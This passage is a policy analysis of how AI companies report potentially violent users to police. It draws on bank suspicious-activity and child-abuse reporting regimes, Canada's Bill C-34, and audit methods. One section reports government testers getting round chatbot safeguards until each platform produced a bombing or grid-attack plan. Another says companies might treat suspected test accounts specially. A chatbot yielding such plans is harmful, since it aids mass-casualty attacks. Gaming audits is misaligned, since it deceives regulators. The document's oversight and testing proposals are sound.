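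OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, so nothing like this has happened there. One reason is that its referrals are voluntary, and another is probably that a wrongful referral can become news and drive users away. Banks face less of that risk because their customers rarely learn about a report. This secrecy protects investigations, but it also means a bank is less likely to lose customers over a weak report.

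### Evidence for and against the model

American figures from the years before Takáts's paper fit the model fairly well. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were becoming convinced that they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not anything was suspicious. Takáts also mentions Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, as a victim of a false report.

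However, these are national totals with no comparison group, and prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons. For instance, the FBI moved many agents from ordinary crime to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they exclude cases in which a report helped convict someone of a more serious crime, such as drug dealing.

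In 2019, Britain's Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, found that about 15% of a sample of reports requesting consent did not meet the low legal standard of suspicion. Bank employees in Britain can go to prison for failing to report, so some probably filed these reports to protect themselves.

The best evidence against the model comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how reporting changed at inspected banks with how it changed at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

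This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that more pressure improves reporting when banks start out doing too little, as Italian banks may have been. Inspectors can also teach a bank what to look for, which a fine cannot do. The Italian result is therefore better evidence for inspecting AI companies than for fining them heavily for each missed attack.

Takáts proposes smaller fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks more selective about what they report, and the government could return the money to the industry so that banks as a group lost nothing. Charging an AI company for warning the police about a possible murder would be hard to defend, and might discourage an important warning. Publishing how many of a company's referrals the police found useful would give it some of the same incentive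 to be selective without a fee.

### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

FinCEN has started to move in the direction Takáts suggested, though its penalties are much larger than when he wrote. They totaled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it from TD Bank. The number of suspicious activity reports has grown from about 700,000 in 2004 to 4.8 million.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that deposits near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a report. They also confirmed that banks do not have to run a separate review of a customer after each report or document a decision not to file. The guidance did not change banks' legal duties. A Treasury official said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025). Dropping the records of decisions not to file saves time but makes it harder for outsiders to study missed cases,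 so AI companies should keep records of their own decisions not to report.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change. If a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running that programme, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report every illegal transaction. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule aimed at "significant or systemic" failures.

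The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported a debate over whether it would improve supervision or weaken it. If the model is right, banks should respond by filing fewer, better reports. If they were already filing too few, they will probably miss more crime.

GAO cites a FinCEN analysis that found doubling the dollar limits would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%. Banks decide on most SARs by judgement, so changing their incentives matters more for SARs than raising the limits.

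New technology may undo some of the reforms. A financial-crime expert interviewed by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer". Takáts predicted the same thing 20 years earlier, reasoning that banks would be more inclined to file defensively if reports took less work. In a bank industry survey cited in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, the average SAR took 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. If software cuts this to a few minutes, the effort of filing will do little to limit the number of reports.

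OpenAI could keep its referrals slow and careful, because 200 referrals a quarter, at 21 hours each, would need only eight or nine full-time investigators.

### Reports of child sexual abuse images

The CyberTipline is a second compulsory system, and it already covers AI companies. Companies use it to report child sexual abuse images to the American clearing house NCMEC. Since 2024, a large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report such images can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and up to $1 million for later ones. The law gives companies immunity for reporting unless they act with malice or reckless disregard for the risk of harm.

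The tip line received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a change that let companies combine reports about the same viral material or incident. OpenAI made 126,597 reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content, in the first half of 2026. At its third-quarter rate, the company would make about 400 violence referrals in half a year, or roughly one for every 300 reports of suspected child abuse material.

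In 2024 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study based on interviews with 66 people at technology companies, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere. Officers said they could not keep up with the volume of reports and often could not tell which of two similar reports would lead to a child in danger. Many companies left important fields empty, such as those identifying the offender. Some sent widely shared jokes and memes without marking them as such. If a company didn't state that an employee had viewed a file, NCMEC or the police might need a warrant to open it, which slowed urgent cases along with trivial ones.

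AI companies have since added to the problem. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it collected for training AI models, according to Bloomberg. Amazon didn't say where the files came from, so the police could do nothing with the reports. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanning to flag too much rather than too little. This is reasonable for keeping abuse images out of a model, but much less so when every match is reported to the authorities.

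Even for a legal category as clear as child sexual abuse material, many reports concern people who have committed no crime. German federal police received about 206,000 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and judged that nearly half concerned nothing illegal under German law. The San Francisco father whose medical photographs Google reported had also committed no crime.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) acknowledges that incomplete and duplicate reports waste investigators' time. It recommends that companies state who was involved, what happened, where and when, mark the most urgent cases, and combine reports about the same user. It also recommends that a person check each case before the company reports it, and that reports about messages include enough of the chat to establish its meaning, "not only isolated excerpts". This is good advice, but OpenAI's violence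 referrals in Florida and Brazil apparently did not follow it, since both left out ChatGPT's replies.

### Lessons for referrals about violence

| | Bank SAR (US) | CyberTipline report | OpenAI violence referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standard | Reason to suspect | Knowledge of apparent abuse material | Imminent and credible risk |
| Deadline | 30 days, or up to 60 without a suspect | As soon as reasonably possible | None published |
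| Recipient | A government database | NCMEC, then the police | The FBI or police |
| Protection for an honest mistake | Broad immunity | Immunity, except for malice or recklessness | Emergency exception in privacy law, if it applies |
| Annual volume | 4.8 million (fiscal year 2025) | 20.5 million (2024) | About 800 at the third-quarter rate of 2026 |

Lawmakers who want AI companies to report more should model the companies' immunity on the CyberTipline's rather than the banks'. An investigator who honestly misreads a threat needs protection, or the company's lawyers will block difficult referrals. But a company that sends someone's name to the police without anyone reading the chat should remain liable for what follows. Complete immunity, combined with heavy penalties for missed attacks, would create the one-sided incentives that Takáts describes.

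Penalties work better if they depend on how a company runs its whole system, including how it reviews flags and handles urgent cases. The proposed American bank rules take this approach. This approach is harder to accept for violence, because a single "isolated" failure can leave eight people dead, as in Tumbler Ridge. The families' lawsuits can still address such a failure, and a court can examine what the staff knew, which a fixed fine for every attacker who had used a chatbot would ignore.

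Standard forms could reduce the harm from weak reports. Takáts's result depends on the bank being unable to convey how suspicious a transaction is, but an AI company can tell the police how concerning a conversation is. Its form could include both sides of the relevant conversation, the reviewer's reasons for concern, whether anyone read the whole exchange, and a rating of how likely and how urgent the danger is. The American Bankers Association similarly wants banks to be able to mark their most important SARs. A company afraid of blame might rate everything as urgent, but the police would notice after a few dozen cases.

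The police could then tell the company what they found. The bankers' association complains that a bank typically "hears nothing more" after filing a report, and Britain's National Crime Agency does not routinely update those who file reports. Answering 4.8 million reports would be a huge task, but answering 200 a quarter would take a few telephone calls a day. If OpenAI learned that most of its referrals about former partners were serious and most of those about public figures were jokes, it could adjust its review. Making this feedback possible is a strong argument for keeping the number of referrals low.

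### How money differs from violent thoughts

Financial investigators can check a report against bank statements, tax returns and company records, which last for years. A chat contains much less that an officer can verify. If a user writes that he has bought a gun, the sale may appear in a register, or he may have invented it. A launderer also has to keep moving money, so a bank that misses one payment may catch the next, while someone planning a mass shooting usually carries out only one attack.

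The 30-day SAR deadline would be far too long for most threats. A report filed that late can still help trace stolen money, but Martin's supervisor could be dead by then. The slow process benefits innocent customers, because most SARs stay in a database and don't lead to a visit from an officer. A false SAR can still lead a bank to close someone's account.

Putting weak reports about violence in a similar database might therefore seem sensible. Officers could search it when they had another reason to worry about someone. This could have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where the authorities considered returning seized guns without knowing about the June 2025 chats. American police, regulators and security agencies already use FinCEN's data this way, and 464 agencies can search it directly.

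But a suspicious activity report records something a customer did with money, even if it turns out to be legal. A database of alarming chats would mostly record thoughts, and having violent thoughts is not a crime. It would include novelists, abuse survivors and teenagers who make tasteless jokes, and most of them would never learn they were in it or get a chance to explain. If a government built one anyway, it should let officers search it only for specific decisions, such as whether to return someone's guns, and delete each report after a year unless another about the same person followed.

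## How a regulator could audit detection and reporting

A banking regulator can read a bank's files and ask why it did not report a particular customer. Anyone who wants to know how well an AI company spots dangerous users mostly has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

### What outsiders can check today

OpenAI's transparency page gives no count of referrals about violence. The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, should fill part of that gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to safety problems, and to provide anonymised examples, "relevant data" and an update every six months. Because OpenAI will pick the examples and the data, readers will probably learn more about how the process should work than about how often it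 goes wrong.

OpenAI also publishes yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires companies to indicate the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but a regulator could learn little about the detection of threats from a single error rate that also covers spam and fraud. The Act also requires independent audits, which are more demanding, but only for services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Designation requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, who checks whether it obeys the Act. The audit would therefore cover reports to the police only if Article 18, the duty to report suspected crimes, applies to chatbots.

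### Safety plans and inspections under Bill C-34

Canada's Bill C-34 would give a regulator much more information. Clause 58 of the House of Commons first-reading text would require the operator of a regulated chatbot to send a safety plan to the new Digital Safety Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would have to describe "the criteria and processes, if any" that the operator uses to decide whether to tell the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person.

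| Information about referrals | Goes to the Commission | Goes to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and process, "if any" | Yes | Yes, apart from trade secrets and other protected details |
| Number of referrals | Yes | Yes, unless it could prejudice an investigation |
| Police forces contacted | Yes | Yes, unless it could prejudice an investigation |
| Circumstances of each referral | Yes | No |
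| Cases that staff reviewed and dismissed | Only if regulations require it | Only if regulations require it |
| What the police found | Only if regulations require it | Only if regulations require it |

The words "if any" let a company comply by stating that it has no criteria, which would still be informative. Anthropic, for example, has no published threshold, so it would have to state one or admit that it has none.

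The plan must also describe the company's staffing and assess how well its safety measures work, but both requirements concern other duties in the bill, which don't include referral to the police. A company could therefore leave out the team that decides whom to report. The Commission could close this gap by regulation, but Parliament could do so sooner by amending the bill. *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, is open to "reasonable" amendments. MediaPolicy.ca reports that Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary has advised members of parliament to list the subjects that every plan must cover. Her list includes addictive design and content moderation but doesn't mention the police.

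The Commission can summon witnesses and make them testify under oath. Its inspectors can demand documents from anyone who holds them, and with consent or a warrant they can enter a company's premises or connect to its computers remotely. Using these powers on a company whose staff and servers are in California may be harder than the bill implies.

The inspectors' job, however, is to check compliance with the Act, which only provides for guidelines on when a company should tell the police. An inspector could not fine a company because its staff had ignored a credible threat, but could fine it for misleading the Commission, by up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is more. A company could face that fine if it had stated in its plan that a senior investigator reads every escalated case within a day, and its records showed a wait of a week. This also gives companies a reason to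 write vague plans.

Companies must keep whatever records are necessary to show that they comply. Since they don't have to refer anyone, a company could argue that records of dismissed cases are unnecessary. The Commission's regulations should explicitly require companies to keep them.

Employees may know things that are not in the records. The bill would let them write to the Commission in confidence, but only "a person in Canada" could make a submission, which seems to exclude a reviewer in San Francisco. University researchers could not do the inspectors' work, because the bill would let the Commission give accredited organisations access to some company data but not to users' conversations or the circumstances of referrals.

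### Testing the software with planted conversations

GAO, the American congressional auditor, has shown how to test chatbots covertly. Its *Artificial Intelligence* describes tests from spring 2026 in which GAO staff asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026), GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

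On every platform, the testers triggered safeguards that refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The testers got round them with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were feasible.

These tests were realistic because the testers could adapt when a chatbot refused, as a determined attacker would. But they measured what a chatbot would tell a dangerous user, and a regulator also needs to know whether the company would notice that user. GAO's summary mentions suspended accounts but no human review or referral. The tests apparently included no harmless users, so they did not measure false alarms. GAO also labelled the platforms A to D in its results, so readers cannot compare the companies.

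The response matters as much as the alert, because a test that counted only alerts might pass an organisation that did little about them. The American cybersecurity agency CISA staged attacks on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one security team stopped the first intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

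To test detection, a regulator could hire threat assessors to write conversations and have testers type them into ordinary accounts over several weeks. Each dangerous script would need a harmless twin, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score by flagging everyone. For example, one user might ask the earlier example's four questions about a synagogue, and another might ask the same four and then mention that he guards the building as a volunteer. If a company flagged 170 of 200 dangerous scripts and 60 of the 200 twins, its recall on the test would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%, and it would have wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless scripts written to resemble dangerous ones.

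The scripts should include slang, languages other than English, and conversations that change slowly over weeks, because guard models seem weakest on these. Some testers should also get themselves banned and then open a second account on the same device, because OpenAI missed the second account Jesse Van Rootselaar opened after it banned her first.

To keep police from raiding a tester's home, a few senior people at the company and in the police would need a sealed list of the test accounts. They could then stop a referral after the company had sent it and before any officer acted on it. Nobody else at the company should know which accounts are tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road, and an AI company might similarly take special care with accounts it suspected were tests. To make the accounts harder to spot, testers should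 open them months beforehand and also use them for ordinary things like recipes and homework.

A regulator with inside access could run thousands more scripts directly through the flagging software. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave similar access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which received internal policy guidance and access to safety-monitoring models for tests on biological misuse. The regulator would still need covert accounts to see what the staff do with a flag.

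The software will probably do better on planted conversations than on real ones. Threat assessors write the planted conversations to include warning signs they know about, and a real attacker may show other signs or none.

### Checking the reviewers

An auditor can test human judgement by giving old cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision. In a double-blind check, the first reviewer also doesn't know which cases will get a second reading. The sample must include dismissed cases as well as escalated ones, or the auditor won't find wrongful dismissals.

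Simple agreement between the two is misleading when most cases are harmless. If each reviewer escalates 10% of cases at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 90% of cases, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This means they achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, so a panel of outside threat assessors should judge some of the same cases.

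This method could test O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now report the June 2025 account. An auditor could change the names and recognisable details, mix the conversations with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and count how many reviewers referred each account. If they referred the disguised account and nearly all the others, the new criteria would barely distinguish it from the accounts of users who never hurt anyone.

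### Delays, unequal treatment and results

The company's records should show when software flagged a case, when someone first opened it, when it went to a senior investigator and when the police confirmed receiving it. The auditor should publish the time that the slowest tenth of urgent cases took, with weekends shown separately, because an average would hide dangerous delays such as Anthropic's in the San Francisco rifle case. It should also look for the first message that ought to have caused a flag and measure the delay from there. Otherwise, a company that took six weeks to flag a threat would appear fast if it reported the threat within an hour of the flag.

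To check for bias, testers can send the software two versions of a conversation that differ only in dialect, language or the user's apparent religion. Suppose they send 400 pairs, with one version in each pair written in African American English. The software treats both versions the same in most pairs, but in 30 it flags only the African American English version and in 10 only the other. If dialect made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand such tests. Testers could vary the target in the same way to find out whether a threat against an AI executive is reported to the police sooner than one against a former girlfriend.

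The police should send the results of referrals to the auditor as well as to the company, so that the company can't publish only its successes. A short form would be enough to record whether officers found the person, whether they found a weapon or an intended victim, what help or charges followed, and whether anyone was hurt or jailed because of the report. The auditor should not automatically count "no further action" as a false positive, since an officer's visit may have changed the person's mind. But if most referrals end that way and officers find no weapon or intended victim, the threshold is probably too low.

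### Counting missed cases

Dangerous users whom a company never noticed are much harder to count. An auditor can't know which of them would have attacked, so in practice a missed case is an account that the company didn't escalate but trained assessors would have.

The obvious method is to read random accounts. If a share *q* of all accounts are missed cases, the chance that *n* random accounts contain none is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

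(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*

If assessors read a million random accounts and find no missed case, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed cases is about 3 per million, or 1,500 among 500 million users. In the earlier invented example, only 500 of the 500 million users were planning an attack. Even if the company had missed all of them, a random sample of a million accounts would include none of them about 37% of the time.

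Reading a million accounts at ten minutes each would take about 100 people a year. Nearly everything they read would be the private conversations of harmless people. If they recognised only 80% of the dangerous accounts they read, the upper bound would rise to 1,875.

**Sampling by risk score.** Auditors can find more missed cases by concentrating on accounts that almost triggered a flag. Suppose the software gives every account a risk score, and assessors read 20,000 of the million highest-scoring accounts that it did not flag and find four missed cases. Each account they read represents 50, so they estimate 200 missed cases in this group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55 to 510. This estimate is far more useful than the result of the random sample and requires a fiftieth of the reading.

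The method is weak for the other 499 million accounts. If the assessors read 20,000 of those and find nothing, then by the same formula there could still be about 75,000 missed cases. The estimate of 200 is therefore close to the true total only if dangerous users rarely get low scores. People who write indirectly, or in a language the software handles badly, may well get low scores, so the method tends to undercount the cases the software is worst at finding.

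A regulator can estimate how many dangerous accounts a detection system misses by comparing it with a second system that works differently. Suppose the first finds 40 dangerous accounts and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second system has found half of the first one's cases, which suggests that it finds about half of all cases. Its 30 would then be half of a total of about 60. Together the systems have found 50, so about ten remain undetected. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two systems miss cases independently, and if both miss the same quiet users, the true number is higher.

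The auditor can also start with people who carried out attacks and ask every large AI company whether they had accounts. OpenAI did this after the attacks in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge. Suppose that 50 attackers in one year had accounts with one company, and 20 of them had written about violence beforehand. The company flagged 12 of those 20 and referred three to the police. Recall for the whole process is then 15%, with eight cases missed because they were never flagged and nine because they were flagged but not referred. With only 20 people, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so it would make sense to enlarge the sample by including serious attacks on partners, which are much more common than mass shootings.

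Tracing can be unfair to a company that does well. If its referrals stopped nine out of ten would-be attackers, the auditor would see only the one who was not stopped. Including people arrested while preparing an attack would partly correct this. The method also misses attackers who used false names or ran a model on their own computers, and it gives no information about harmless people. Assessors who know that a user became a killer will read warnings into harmless messages, so they should review the chats without knowing who attacked, mixed with those of similar users who attacked nobody.

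Despite these flaws, tracing is probably the best of the three methods, because it is the only one that starts from violence that happened. The regulator can then read near misses to see whether the company is improving, since most years have too few attacks to reveal a change.

### Auditors and private conversations

An audit would let even more strangers read people's chats. This is a good argument against reviewing a million random chats, but a weaker one against planting test conversations, which involve no private users. For the other checks, auditors could read chats with the names removed, on the company's computers, and take away only their counts and scores. They would also need a rule for what to do if they found a live threat. Passing it to the company's senior investigators would be better than calling the police themselves, which could turn the audit into a government search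 of private chats.

Bill C-34 protects chats that reach the Commission, but only if the Commission is satisfied that the operator has agreed with the user to keep them confidential. It is unclear whether a company meets that condition if its terms let its staff read the chats. Parliament could settle this by making every user's conversation confidential. Under the bill, confidential material that the Commission has not disclosed can't be used as evidence in most court cases, which would keep an audit from becoming a way to gather evidence against users.

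The auditor's independence matters too. According to Schuler, the digital rights group OpenMedia testified that the Commission would have less structural independence than the Privacy Commissioner and less financial independence than the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. OpenMedia also wants companies to assess whether the effect of their safety measures on privacy and expression is proportionate. The number of users whose chats staff read for each referral would be a useful figure. It was about 93 in the earlier invented example, and a company with a figure of 10,000 would need to explain why it was so high.

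### Secrecy and the wrong targets

Publishing a threshold in detail might help some people stay below it. An attacker learns almost nothing from the phrase "imminent and credible risk", but could learn a lot from a blocklist or from the score that triggers a flag. Companies should publish their standard in words and show the technical settings only to the auditor.

Bill C-34 requires too much secrecy. A company's public plan may not contain "any information about the circumstances" of a referral, even information that could not harm an investigation. Read strictly, this would prevent a company from saying in its plan that half of its referrals concerned former partners. The company could still publish such figures elsewhere, as OpenAI may do in its Community Safety Report. The same ban applies to the Commission's reports. It should cover only details that could identify a case, so that totals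 can be published.

The number of referrals would usually be public, and people may treat it as a score. After an attack, politicians could ask why one company reported 40 users when its rival reported 400. The first company could then raise its number by reporting weaker cases, as banks do when they fear fines. A regulator should set no target for referrals and should publish their number only alongside the results from the police and the false alarms from the planted tests.

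The review required by the bill is also biased towards a high volume of reports. Within three years, the minister must begin reviewing the law, and must later report on how well companies' measures get dangerous content to the police and recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. The bill does not require the minister to count people reported in error, so a company that sent the police every alarming conversation would do very well in the review.
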